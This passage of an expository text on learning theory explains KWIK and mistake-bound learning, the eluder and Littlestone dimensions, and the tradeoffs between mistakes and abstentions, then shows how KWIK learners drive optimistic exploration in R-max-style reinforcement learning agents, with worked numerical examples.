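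Conjunctions that may involve many variables force the learner to ask too often. Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010) note in *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* that enumeration works if the conjunction has a small, fixed number of variables. For example, there are 45 ways to choose two variables out of ten, so the learner asks at most 44 questions.

### Defaulting to "false"

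A mistake-bound learner can handle conjunctions of any length with a standard method that Walsh, Subramanian and their co-authors also describe. The learner keeps a list of the variables that might be in the conjunction, starting with all n. It predicts "true" if every variable on the list is 1, and "false" otherwise. Whenever an input turns out to be true, the learner crosses off every variable that was 0 in that input.

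Suppose the target is "variables 2 and 5" and there are ten variables:

1. An input has ones at 2, 5, 7 and 8. The learner predicts "false", which is wrong, and crosses off the other six variables.
2. An input has ones at 2, 5, 8 and 9. The learner predicts "false" because variable 7 is 0. It is wrong again and crosses off variable 7.
3. An input has ones at 1, 2 and 5. The learner makes its third mistake, crosses off variable 8 and is left with the correct conjunction.

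The learner never crosses off a variable that belongs to the conjunction, since such a variable is 1 in every true input. Its "true" predictions are therefore always right. When it wrongly predicts "false", some variable on the list was 0 in a true input, so each mistake removes at least one variable and the learner makes at most n mistakes. If the conjunction may also contain negated variables, the list starts with 2n entries. The first true input removes n of them, so the limit rises only to n + 1.

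This works because true inputs carry much more information than false ones. Suppose the first input has five ones. If it is true, none of the five variables set to 0 can be in the conjunction, which leaves only 2⁵ = 32 of the 1,024 candidates. If it is false, at least one of those variables is in the conjunction, but the learner can't tell which. That rules out only the 32 candidates that would have made the input true and leaves 992.

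A learner that defaults to "false" doesn't have to learn anything from false inputs. A KWIK learner can't use a default, because if the default were wrong, the run would fail and the learner wouldn't see the label that could correct it.

The method also works for some rules that contain "or". The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" is true exactly when "a or c", "a or d", "b or c" and "b or d" are all true. If the learner treats each pair joined by "or" as a new variable, the rule becomes a conjunction, and the mistake bound stays polynomial as long as the number of alternatives is fixed. This doesn't help a KWIK learner, because the class still includes all the ordinary conjunctions.

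### The eluder dimension

In the 2011 journal version of their KWIK paper, Li and colleagues left open what property of a hypothesis class determines how many questions a learner needs. For problems without noise, a measure from another branch of learning theory determines this number.

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, studied *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. They wanted to measure how much the rewards of some actions reveal about the rewards of others. They imagine a politician who tries to hide her true position from reporters, but whose every answer must tell them something that doesn't follow from what she has already said. The *eluder dimension* is essentially the number of answers she can give before the reporters have worked out her position.

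For yes-or-no functions and a target h* in H, a list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₘ is an *eluder sequence* if, for each xᵢ, some hypothesis in H agrees with h* on all the earlier inputs but disagrees with it on xᵢ. The eluder dimension of H is the length of the longest such sequence for any target in H. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) states the condition in terms of the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels seen so far. At each step, the hypotheses in this set still disagree about the next input.

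This number is exactly the best possible KWIK bound when labels contain no noise:

- **The learner can't ask fewer questions.** The adversary shows the longest eluder sequence and labels it according to h*. At each input, h* and some other surviving hypothesis give different answers, and either might be the target, so the learner has to output ⊥.
- **It needn't ask more.** Suppose the learner outputs ⊥ only when the surviving hypotheses disagree. At least one of them must then disagree with h* on the current input, although it agrees with h* on every input the learner has already asked about. The inputs that led to questions therefore form an eluder sequence, which can't be longer than the eluder dimension.

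The equality concerns only the number of questions. Checking whether the surviving hypotheses disagree may still take a very long time.

The same argument works for functions with numerical values if the learner must predict those values exactly. For linear functions with n weights, the eluder dimension is n, because an input is new only if it is linearly independent of the earlier ones. This can improve on enumeration. In the bar problem, let xᵢ be 1 if regular i is present and 0 if not. If i is the instigator and p is the peacemaker, there is a fight when xᵢ − xᵢxₚ = 1. This expression is linear in the 10 variables and their 45 pairwise products, so the owner needs at most 55 questions, compared with up to 89 for enumeration.

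Russo and Van Roy's original definition does not fix the target, so it can give a larger number. Suppose a hidden card is one of two red cards and two black ones. The three possible questions are what colour it is, which red card it is (or "neither"), and which black card it is (or "neither"). Once the learner knows the colour, it needs to ask only one of the other questions, so it never has to ask more than two. The original definition counts three. It includes the question about red cards because the two red cards would give different answers, and the question about black cards because the two black ones would, even though the answer about colour rules out one of the pairs.

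### The Littlestone dimension

A different measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, gives the best possible mistake bound. It is the depth of the deepest tree an adversary can build under these rules. Each branching point holds an input, and the two branches below it carry different labels for that input. Every path from top to bottom must have the same length and fit some hypothesis in H.

With such a tree, the adversary can cause one mistake per level. It shows the input at the top, waits for a prediction, announces that the other label is correct and moves down that branch. The learner can hold its mistakes to the same number by dividing the surviving hypotheses into two groups according to their predictions. It then predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole, because joining their trees would produce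 one that was a level deeper. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. (An extended version of this dimension covers learners that may ask questions and also make a few mistakes.)

Both labels in the tree must leave enough hypotheses to continue for the full depth, whereas only the true label must do this in an eluder sequence, and the other label may have just one hypothesis supporting it. A mistake-bound learner can ignore that hypothesis until it turns out to be right, but a KWIK learner has to ask.

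The number of hypotheses limits both measures. Each of the 2ᴸ paths in a tree of depth L requires a different hypothesis, so the Littlestone dimension is at most log₂|H|. Hanneke shows that the eluder dimension of a finite class of yes-or-no functions is at least log₂|H| and at most |H| − 1. An adversary can force at least log₂|H| questions by repeatedly picking an input on which the surviving hypotheses disagree and giving the label that at least half of them predict. With 1,024 hypotheses, at least two remain after nine questions, so the adversary can force a tenth.

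Classes with 1,024 functions can lie at either end of that range:

| Class | Best mistake bound | Best KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|
| Parities of 10 bits | 10 | 10 |
| Monotone conjunctions of 10 variables | 10 | 1,023 |
| Thresholds on a scale with 1,023 positions | 10 | 1,023 |
| Functions true for one string of 10 bits | 1 | 1,023 |

A *parity* function is true if an odd number of its chosen bits are 1. Suppose the learner has seen that 1100 is true and 0110 is false. Adding the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 1010, which must be true whichever bits were chosen. Each label is a linear equation, so for ten-bit strings, the labels of ten linearly independent inputs determine the function. Each question halves the number of candidate functions, whereas a false label for a conjunction may remove only one.

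### Needles and thresholds

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) identifies two patterns behind large eluder dimensions in yes-or-no classes. (Gene Li, the first author, is not the Li who proposed KWIK learning.) One is a *star*, a set of inputs where, for each input, some hypothesis differs from the target on that input and no other in the set. The 252 inputs with five ones form a star, so their order doesn't matter. The other is a *threshold sequence*, in which each hypothesis agrees with the target up to some point and disagrees from there on.

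A threshold function might describe an alarm that goes off at or above some unknown temperature. If the adversary starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up one position at a time, the learner can't infer the next answer as long as the alarm stays silent. A KWIK learner can't choose its own inputs, but a learner that could would start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes ten questions for 1,023 positions.

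Li, Foster and their co-authors prove that the eluder dimension is infinite only when star or threshold sequences can be arbitrarily long. If the longest sequence of either kind has length m, the eluder dimension is at least m and at most 4ᵐ. Their proof uses Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure, to show that a long enough eluder sequence always contains a long star or threshold sequence. They also show that no polynomial in m could replace the upper limit. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the same result for classes of policies.

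Hanneke later found a simpler test for whether the eluder dimension is finite. Every infinite class of yes-or-no functions has an infinite eluder dimension, and an adversary can keep a KWIK learner asking forever. Enumeration works only for finite classes, and no other method works for infinite classes of yes-or-no functions either. A mistake-bound learner can handle some infinite classes. For example, there are infinitely many functions that are true for exactly one whole number, but the learner makes at most one mistake on this class.

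Hanneke's result does not apply to linear functions because their labels can take infinitely many values, so one label can rule out infinitely many hypotheses. The learner loses that advantage if it sees only whether w · x is positive or negative. Li, Foster and their co-authors note that these linear classifiers have infinite eluder dimension.

### Approximate answers and noise

When labels are noisy, the learner can't tell whether two functions agree exactly, so Russo and Van Roy also define the eluder dimension at a scale ε. An input is new at scale ε if two functions in the class differ on it by more than ε, even though their squared differences on the earlier inputs add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension d(ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is new at the same scale, which can be ε or larger.

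This leads to a KWIK learner for noisy labels, although Russo and Van Roy developed the method for bandits. The learner finds the function that best fits its stored labels by least squares. It also keeps every function whose squared differences from that one, added up over the stored inputs, come to at most β. The number β has to be large enough that the true function survives with high probability. If the surviving functions differ by at most ε on a new input, the learner can answer with any of them. Otherwise it outputs ⊥. Russo and Van Roy prove that the survivors can differ by more than ε at most

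(4β/ε² + 1) · d(ε)

times, and this limits the number of questions.

For linear functions with n weights, both β and d(ε) are proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors. This gives a bound of Õ(n²/ε²), which is 10,000 for n = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Strehl and Littman's bound of Õ(n³/ε⁴) gives 10 million for the same values. The Õ(n²/ε²) bound also holds when the environment reacts to the labels, unlike the smaller Õ(n/ε²) bound of Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors.

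*Generalized linear models* pass w · x through an increasing curve, such as the S-shaped logistic curve that turns any number into a probability. Russo and Van Roy's limit on d(ε) for these models is about r² times the limit for linear functions, where r is the curve's steepest slope divided by its shallowest. If w · x ranges from −5 to 5, the logistic curve has r ≈ 38, so the limit is about 1,400 times the linear one. Li, Foster and their co-authors knew of no proof that the factor r² is necessary. A more recent paper, *Eluder dimension* (2026), gives a lower bound on these models' prediction losses in terms of a similar ratio of slopes.

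If the curve is flat anywhere, r is infinite and the limit is useless. This is the case for the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), a basic component of many neural networks, which outputs w · x + b if that is positive and zero otherwise. Li, Foster and their co-authors show that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU grows exponentially with its number of inputs. A ReLU can be zero almost everywhere and rise to a small bump in one direction. If the target is zero everywhere, each label rules out a bump in one direction but leaves the others possible. With ten inputs and bumps 0.05 high, their construction has at least 100,000 separate directions, and with 20 inputs at least 10 billion. A KWIK learner with an allowed error below 0.025 has to ask about every one of them, because no single prediction is that close to both 0 and 0.05.

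An agent that only has to find a good action may not need to search all those directions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the exponential result for a single ReLU "a bit disappointing", but notes that a different algorithm can do better on the bandit version of the problem. That algorithm can't help a KWIK learner, which must answer accurately on any input the adversary chooses.

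## How many questions are saved by allowing a few mistakes?

A KWIK learner must ask whenever even one surviving hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which is why it needs so many questions to learn thresholds and conjunctions. A learner that may be wrong once can ignore a small minority of dissenting hypotheses. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may make up to k mistakes and try to give as few don't-know replies as possible. Setting k to zero gives the KWIK model, and forbidding don't-know replies gives the mistake-bound model.

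In this model the learner sees the true label after every answer, not only after ⊥. The labels after predictions make no difference when k = 0, because the learner then predicts only when it is certain. When k > 0, the learner needs these labels to find out which of its predictions were wrong.

For the functions that are true for exactly one ten-bit string, permitting a single mistake cuts the number of questions from 1,023 to zero, because a mistake-bound learner, which always has to answer, makes at most one mistake. In most classes, the useful values of k, the number of permitted mistakes, are well below the number a mistake-bound learner would make.

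### One mistake

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no hypotheses and no noise. For each input, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses predict each label. If fewer than 10 predict the minority label, it predicts the majority label. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥.

Each question removes at least 10 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 10 questions before its first mistake. If a prediction is wrong, every hypothesis in the majority is ruled out, leaving fewer than 10. The learner then switches to enumeration and asks fewer than 10 more questions. It asks at most 20 questions in total, compared with 99 for a KWIK learner. For a class of any size, a threshold of √|H| gives at most 2√|H| questions.

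A threshold that falls during the run does better. Sayedi and colleagues compare the problem to a puzzle in which a person has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. In a building with 100 floors, she drops the first egg from floor 14. If it breaks, she tries floors 1 to 13 in order with the second egg. If it survives, she goes up 13 floors to floor 27, then 12 more to floor 39, and so on. Each drop of the first egg leaves one fewer drop for the second, so she shortens each jump by one floor, and 14 drops are always enough.

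The broken first egg corresponds to the learner's one mistake. With 100 hypotheses, the learner can start by predicting if at most 13 are in the minority and asking if there are 14 or more. It lowers this limit by one after each question. There are two cases:

- **The learner never makes a mistake.** Its questions remove at least 14 hypotheses, then 13, then 12. After 11 questions it has removed at least 14 + 13 + … + 4 = 99, which leaves only the true one.
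- **The learner makes a mistake when the limit is t.** It has asked 13 − t questions, and at most t hypotheses remain. Enumeration needs at most t − 1 more questions, which makes 12 in total.

For large classes, the number of questions is about √(2|H|). For 100 hypotheses, this formula gives 14.1, but this learner needs at most 12 questions.

### More than one mistake

With k mistakes available, the learner can start with a higher threshold of |H|^(k/(k+1)). It asks at most |H|^(1/(k+1)) questions before the first mistake, which leaves at most |H|^(k/(k+1)) hypotheses and k − 1 mistakes. Repeating the argument for each remaining mistake gives a limit of

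(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

questions. For a million hypotheses, this is 2,000 questions with one mistake and 300 with two, compared with 999,999 with none. Once k reaches log₂|H|, the learner can always follow the majority and never ask, because each mistake at least halves the number of hypotheses.

However, the learner has to tally the votes of all the surviving hypotheses, and there may be far too many to count. For some classes, researchers have found ways to avoid the tally.

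### Disjunctions

A *monotone disjunction* joins some of n variables with "or", as in "variable 2 or variable 5 is 1". Swapping ones and zeros, and "true" and "false", turns it into a conjunction, so with ten variables an adversary can again force a KWIK learner to ask 1,023 questions.

Sayedi and colleagues give a fast algorithm that makes at most n/2 mistakes. It sorts the variables into those that belong to the disjunction, those that don't, and those it is undecided about. For each input, it looks at the variables set to 1. If any of them belongs, the answer is "true", and if none can belong, the answer is "false". In the remaining cases, the reply depends on how many undecided variables are set to 1:

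- With only one, the learner outputs ⊥. The label shows whether that variable belongs.
- With two or more, it predicts "true". If it is wrong, none of those variables belongs.

Suppose the target is "2 or 5" and the first input has ones at 1 and 3. The learner predicts "true", is wrong, and rules out both variables. The next input has ones at 3 and 5. Of these, only variable 5 is undecided, so the learner asks, and the label "true" shows that 5 is in the target.

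Each mistake settles at least two variables and each question settles one. With n variables, a learner that makes M mistakes therefore asks at most n − 2M questions. With ten variables, the total number of mistakes and questions never exceeds ten.

As with conjunctions, one label is much more informative than the other. If two undecided variables are set to 1, the label "false" rules out both, but "true" shows only that at least one of them belongs. If the learner predicts "true", it makes a mistake only when the label is "false", the more informative one.

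A second algorithm lowers the limit on mistakes to n/3 by asking about such pairs. If the label is "true", it records that at least one of the two variables belongs. It predicts "true" only when a mistake would settle at least three variables. It asks at most 3n/2 − 3M questions.

Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, extended this to any fixed fraction of n. With n/k mistakes allowed, their learner stores sets of up to k variables, each containing at least one variable from the disjunction. When too many sets share the same few variables, the learner predicts "true" for any input in which those variables are all 1. If the prediction is wrong, none of the shared variables are in the disjunction, so the learner can remove them from many sets at once. Flemotomos (2018), in *The “Knows What It Knows” Learning Model and Extensions*, explains the algorithm step by step.

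For fixed k, the number of questions grows only linearly with n, but the constant is enormous. In Flemotomos's version of the proof, it is k^(4^(k+1)), or about 10¹²² for k = 3. With 400 variables, this constant alone is larger than the number of possible inputs. For the same number of mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues' method needs at most 1.5 questions per variable.

Demaine and Zadimoghaddam also showed that any learner whose mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n must ask more than a polynomial number of questions. The vote-counting method reaches this limit. With 1,000 variables and 99 mistakes, it asks at most 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 questions, but with 9 mistakes its bound is 10 × 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³¹. It would also have to count votes among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ disjunctions. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam's fastest-growing saving comes from a different algorithm, which runs in polynomial time and makes on the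 order of n log log n/log n mistakes with about n² log log n questions. Its number of mistakes is within a factor of order log log n of the best possible.

### Linear separators with a margin

A linear separator labels an input x according to whether w · x is positive, where w is an unknown vector of d weights. An adversary can keep a KWIK learner asking questions forever by choosing inputs ever closer to the boundary. Sayedi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every input the learner sees has length 1 and satisfies |w · x| ≥ γ, where γ is called the *margin*.

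The learner can't count infinitely many weight vectors, so it compares volumes instead. Each label cuts away part of the region of vectors that fit the data. The margin keeps this region from vanishing, because any vector close enough to the true one labels every input in the same way. The starting volume is at most R times the smallest possible final volume, where

R = (1 + √d/γ)^d.

If less than a fraction 1/R^(1/k) of the current volume supports one label, the learner predicts the other. Otherwise, it asks. Each mistake divides the volume by at least R^(1/k), which can happen at most k times. The number of questions is of order R^(1/k) log R.

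For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is about 1,100 questions if the learner is allowed 10 mistakes and 37,000 if it is allowed 5. Balsubramani points out that the number of allowed mistakes only has to grow in proportion to d to keep the number of questions polynomial in 1/γ.

Computing these volumes exactly is intractable in high dimensions, so the learner estimates them by drawing random points from the region and counting how many fall on each side of the new input's boundary. Sampling takes polynomial time when R^(1/k) is polynomial, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

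### The extended Littlestone dimension

A bound based only on |H| is the same for all classes of the same size. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) define a measure that gives the exact number of questions for each class.

As with the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the adversary's plan is a tree with an input at each branching point. If the learner predicts, the adversary announces the opposite label and follows that branch. If the learner outputs ⊥, the adversary announces a label it chose in advance for that point. Every path must fit some hypothesis in H, but paths may have different lengths. The *extended Littlestone dimension* is the largest number m for which there is a tree where every path with at most k mistakes has at least m steps.

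Each step is a mistake or a question, so m counts both. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that m is the lowest total any deterministic learner can guarantee not to exceed if it may make up to k mistakes. Their optimal learner works out the worst outcome of predicting "true", predicting "false" and asking, then chooses the option whose worst outcome leaves the fewest further steps.

With k = 0, this measure equals the eluder dimension with a fixed target. Once k reaches the ordinary Littlestone dimension, the measure equals that dimension. For the ten-bit parities, both values are 10, and the measure never rises as k grows, so it is 10 for every k. Each mistake on a parity therefore saves only one question.

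Zhang and Chaudhuri also improve the general formula for finite classes, which Balsubramani had expected to be possible. A tree that forces t steps has at least C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) paths, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t, and each path needs a different hypothesis. The adversary can therefore force t steps only if this sum is at most |H|.

| Mistakes allowed | 100 hypotheses, earlier formula | 100 hypotheses, new limit | A million hypotheses, earlier formula | A million hypotheses, new limit |
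|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 126 | 70 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 79 | 42 |

The new limits are lower even though they include mistakes as well as questions. They are also exact for threshold functions, so no formula that depends only on |H| and k can improve on them. Most of the saving comes from allowing the first one or two mistakes.

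### Infinite classes and wrong labels

In infinite classes, allowing an extra mistake may save no questions until enough mistakes are allowed. One example is the class of functions on the whole numbers that are true for at most three numbers. If the learner may make only two mistakes, the adversary can force it to ask forever, but with three allowed, it can predict "false" for every new number and never ask.

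This class has Littlestone dimension 3, but the dimension alone doesn't determine how many mistakes a learner must be allowed. Another class contains every function that is true for exactly one whole number and takes any values on two special inputs. It also has dimension 3, but one allowed mistake is enough, because the learner can ask about the two special inputs and predict "false" for the rest. The extended dimension distinguishes the two classes. For infinite classes, however, the step-by-step formula for computing it may never finish, so each class may need its own proof.

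Zhang and Chaudhuri also allow the true function to differ from some hypothesis in H on up to l inputs. Even if H contains only the function that is always false, allowing three exceptions means the true function can be any function that is true for at most three numbers. A learner limited to two mistakes may then have to ask forever. They prove that letting the learner reply at random does not remove this obstacle.

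If the hypothesis class H is finite and the number of allowed mistakes k is at least the number of exceptions l, the learner's mistakes and questions total at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e ≈ 2.718. With 100 hypotheses and two exceptions, the limit is 815 if two mistakes are allowed, 108 if three are allowed and 51 if five are allowed. For infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove a finite limit when k is at least l + d.

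These results apply only when the set of exceptions is fixed, so an input has the same label every time. Later work on agents with teachers adapts the model to labels with random errors that can differ each time an input appears.

### When mistakes go unnoticed

A battery-powered sensor might classify easy cases itself and send hard ones to a server. It gets a reliable label only when it sends a case, so it gets no feedback on its own mistakes. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study this situation and also allow cases that the sensor should always send. They compare the learner with the best classifier, from a finite class, that makes no mistakes but may abstain.

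The learner keeps every classifier that it has not seen make a mistake. If they all predict the same label, it predicts that label too. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p to see the correct label, and otherwise predicts a label that at least one of them predicts. It will probably discard a classifier after that classifier has made about 1/p mistakes. Over T inputs, these checks add about pT abstentions.

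By varying p, the learner can make about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) more abstentions than the best classifier, for any μ between 0 and 1. No learner can improve both exponents. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found the same exponents for a random stream into which an adversary inserts any number of inputs chosen in advance. They counted abstentions only on the random inputs. In the model of Sayedi and colleagues, by contrast, the number of questions for a finite class doesn't grow with T.

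The constants in Gangrade and colleagues' guarantee are large. With 100 classifiers, a million inputs, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their formula allows about 750,000 mistakes. The formula is more useful for understanding how the trade-off changes over very long runs than for predicting how a real sensor would perform.

### Putting a price on questions

A designer can set a penalty of 1 for each mistake and a smaller penalty c for each abstention, instead of fixing the number of mistakes. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) takes this approach without assuming that any hypothesis is always right. It measures *regret*, the learner's total penalty minus that of the best choice in hindsight. KWIK would correspond to an infinite penalty for mistakes, provided the learner saw every label.

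The learner in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) gives more weight to hypotheses with fewer past errors and abstains more often when the weighted vote is close. It always abstains at a 50–50 split, and a fifth of the time at 90–10. If the penalty for abstaining, c, is below 1/2, the learner's expected regret against the best of N hypotheses is at most ln N/(2(1 − 2c)), however long the run is. With 100 hypotheses, that is 4.6 for c = 0.25 and 11.5 for c = 0.4. This limit goes to infinity as c approaches 1/2, which is the average penalty for guessing by coin toss.

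## How does knowing what is unknown help an agent explore alone?

An agent that explores alone has no teacher to supply a label after a don't-know reply. It has to collect the label itself by going to the right state, taking the action and seeing what happens. It could have used those steps to earn reward elsewhere, so it needs a rule for deciding which unknown outcomes are worth learning.

### R-max

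In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent treats everything unfamiliar as if it were as good as possible. It keeps a complete model of its world and marks each pair of a state and an action as known or unknown. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it. Once it has tried a pair often enough, it marks the pair as known and replaces the imaginary outcome with the outcome frequencies it has observed.

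Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a *discount factor* γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 on every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent gets 0.5 per step if it stays where it is, which is worth 5. It could instead walk to a door it has never opened, but it receives nothing on the way. If the door is six steps away, the trip is worth 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.3 in the agent's model, so the agent goes. If the door is seven steps away, the trip is worth at most 4.8, so the agent stays. It then never learns what is behind the door, but even the best possible outcome would be worth less than staying.

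Optimism of this kind was already common in reinforcement learning, but textbooks treated it as an ad hoc trick. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the policy it produces is "always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". The earlier algorithm E³ has to decide explicitly whether to explore or to exploit what it knows, but R-max does not. The R-max proof also covers games against an opponent, who might prevent the agent from carrying out a plan to explore.

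In theory, the agent must try a pair at least (4NT/ε)³ times before the pair counts as known, when the maximum reward is 1. Here N is the number of states and T is roughly how many steps the best policy needs for its average reward to settle. With 10 states, T = 20 and ε = 0.1, the agent would have to try each pair 512 billion times. It also learns about each pair separately, so it cannot use what it learns about one pair to predict what another will do.

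### Replacing the table with KWIK learners

KWIK-Rmax, the version that Li and colleagues developed, keeps the optimism but replaces the counts with KWIK learners, which can generalise. One learner predicts the probabilities of the next states and another predicts the reward. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It asks both learners about the state-action pairs that matter for its plan.
2. If both give a prediction for a pair, it copies the predictions into its model.
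3. If either outputs ⊥, it enters a loop in the model instead: the action leads back to the same state and pays the maximum reward every time.
4. It computes a good policy for the model and takes the action that the policy recommends.
5. If a learner had output ⊥ for that action, the agent gives it the observed next state or reward as a label. It then updates the model.

While planning a single action, the agent can query the learners about thousands of state-action pairs, because a KWIK learner needs no feedback on its predictions. A ⊥ counts towards the KWIK bound only if the agent takes the action in that pair and gives the learner the resulting label.

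Ordinary R-max is the special case in which the transition learner estimates a separate probability distribution over next states for every state-action pair. If the learner uses linear regression instead, the same agent can handle continuous worlds, where it never visits exactly the same state twice. Strehl and Littman designed their regression learner for continuous worlds in which the next state is a linear function of known features plus noise.

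### What the agent is guaranteed to achieve

An agent is *PAC-MDP* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps it takes is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the size of the problem's description. A step is bad if the agent's expected reward from its current state onwards, given how it will go on learning and acting, is more than ε below what the best policy would earn from the same state. Bad steps can come at any time, as mistakes can in the mistake-bound model.

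The agent is always compared with the best policy from its current state. If it falls into a pit on its first step and cannot climb out, the best policy from inside the pit earns nothing either, so the agent counts as optimal from then on. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend a similar convention, arguing that no learner without prior knowledge could be expected to avoid a wrong first action that leads irreversibly to a bad state. They consider their results most useful for worlds in which every state can be reached from every other.

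The proof that KWIK-Rmax is PAC-MDP starts with the *simulation lemma*, which limits how much errors in a model can distort the value of a policy. Suppose every reward in the model is within ε_R of the truth, and the probability of every event at the next step is within ε_T. The highest possible value is V_max = 1/(1 − γ). On each step, the reward error contributes at most ε_R and the transition error at most γε_T V_max. Adding these up over all future steps, with the usual discount, gives a total error of at most

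(ε_R + γε_T V_max)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and exact rewards, this is 90ε_T. To predict values to within 1, a tenth of the maximum, the model's transition probabilities must be accurate to about 0.011. When γ is close to 1, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and the error it can tolerate in these probabilities shrinks with the square of that number.

The rest of the argument follows from the agent's optimism. Its model is accurate for known pairs and as generous as possible for unknown ones, so the value it expects from its plan is at least the true best value, minus a small error. Now consider the next H steps, where H is about 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm, far enough ahead that later rewards barely matter. There are two possibilities:

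- The agent is very unlikely to reach an unknown pair. Its model is then accurate for almost everything it will meet, so it will earn nearly what it expects, which is nearly the best possible.
- It has a chance of at least about ε/V_max of reaching an unknown pair. It may act badly on these steps, but it has a reasonable chance of collecting a label.

The learners can request only B labels in total, where B is the sum of their KWIK bounds. The second case can therefore come up for only about B × V_max/ε stretches of H steps. Multiplying by H and leaving out constants and logarithms gives the theorem's limit on clearly suboptimal steps:

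(B_T(ε_T, δ) + B_R(ε_R, δ)) / (ε(1 − γ)²).

Here B_T and B_R are the KWIK bounds for transitions and rewards, ε_T is proportional to ε(1 − γ)², and ε_R is proportional to ε(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the agent may act badly on about 100 steps for each don't-know reply. A smaller ε raises the limit because the agent takes more steps per label and the learners need more labels.

The guarantee also assumes that both learners' hypothesis classes contain the truth. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes this assumption. The guarantee counts steps in the world, not computing time, and finding a good policy for the model can be very slow even if the model is small enough to write down.

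### Tables and factored worlds

In a finite MDP with S states and A actions, the transition learner is an input partition of S × A dice, each with S faces. The probability of every event must be accurate, so each die needs a number of rolls proportional to S, and the total is of order S²A/ε_T². Substituting this into the theorem gives

Õ(S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶))

clearly suboptimal steps. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 200 million before constants and logarithms. If the rewards are noisy, the agent also needs a learner for the average reward of each pair, but those are cheaper and do not change the order of the bound.

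Many worlds have too many states for a table. A machine with 20 on-off variables has about a million states, so with five actions a table would need more than five million dice, one for each pair of state and action, and each die would have about a million faces. The layered learner described earlier works for *factored* MDPs, in which each variable depends on only a few others and, given those others and the action, changes independently of the rest. If each variable depends on two others, which have four combinations of values, the learner needs only 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 coins.

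The learner has to estimate each coin more accurately than it would a die in the table, because small errors in 20 variables add up. With n variables, the error allowed for each is ε_T/n, so each coin needs n² times as many tosses. If the influences are unknown, the noisy union for each variable has to compare 190 possible pairs, each with its own set of coins.

| World | Component learners | Don't-know replies about transitions, without logarithms |
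|---|---|---|
| Finite table | Input partition of dice | S²A/ε_T² |
| Factored, with known influences | Coins in an input partition, joined by a cross product | n³2ᴰA/ε_T² |
| Factored, with unknown influences | The same coins, with a noisy union for each variable | C(n, D) · n³2ᴰA/ε_T² |

D is the number of variables that influence each variable, and C(n, D) is the number of ways to choose D variables from n. The last bound is polynomial in n only if D is fixed. SLF-Rmax, the first PAC-MDP algorithm for unknown influences, also required an upper limit on D in advance. The agent can learn the reward with the regression learner of Walsh and colleagues.

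### Why correct guesses can leave an agent stuck

A mistake-bound learner can't take a KWIK learner's place in exploration, even though it can predict conjunctions of n variables with at most n errors, while a KWIK learner may ask exponentially many questions. For example, suppose an agent operates a control panel with ten switches, and the power supply allows exactly five to be on at once. On every step, the agent chooses one of the 252 possible settings and earns a reward of 1 if the right five switches are on, and 0 otherwise. The reward rule is a conjunction of five variables.

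The mistake-bound learner starts with all ten variables on its list and predicts a reward only if all of them are on. It therefore predicts no reward for any of the 252 settings. An agent that plans with these predictions has no reason to prefer one setting to another and may keep the first one forever. If that setting gives no reward, the agent never earns anything, even though the learner makes no mistakes and so stays within its limit of ten.

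A rewarded setting would correct the learner, but the learner's predictions give the agent no reason to look for one. A KWIK learner outputs ⊥ for each setting the agent hasn't tried, so KWIK-Rmax tries them one after another until it finds the reward, which may take 252 steps. No other agent working alone could guarantee to do much better, because a failed setting rules out only itself. The large KWIK bound in this problem reflects how hard the exploration is.

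### Bandits with too many actions to try

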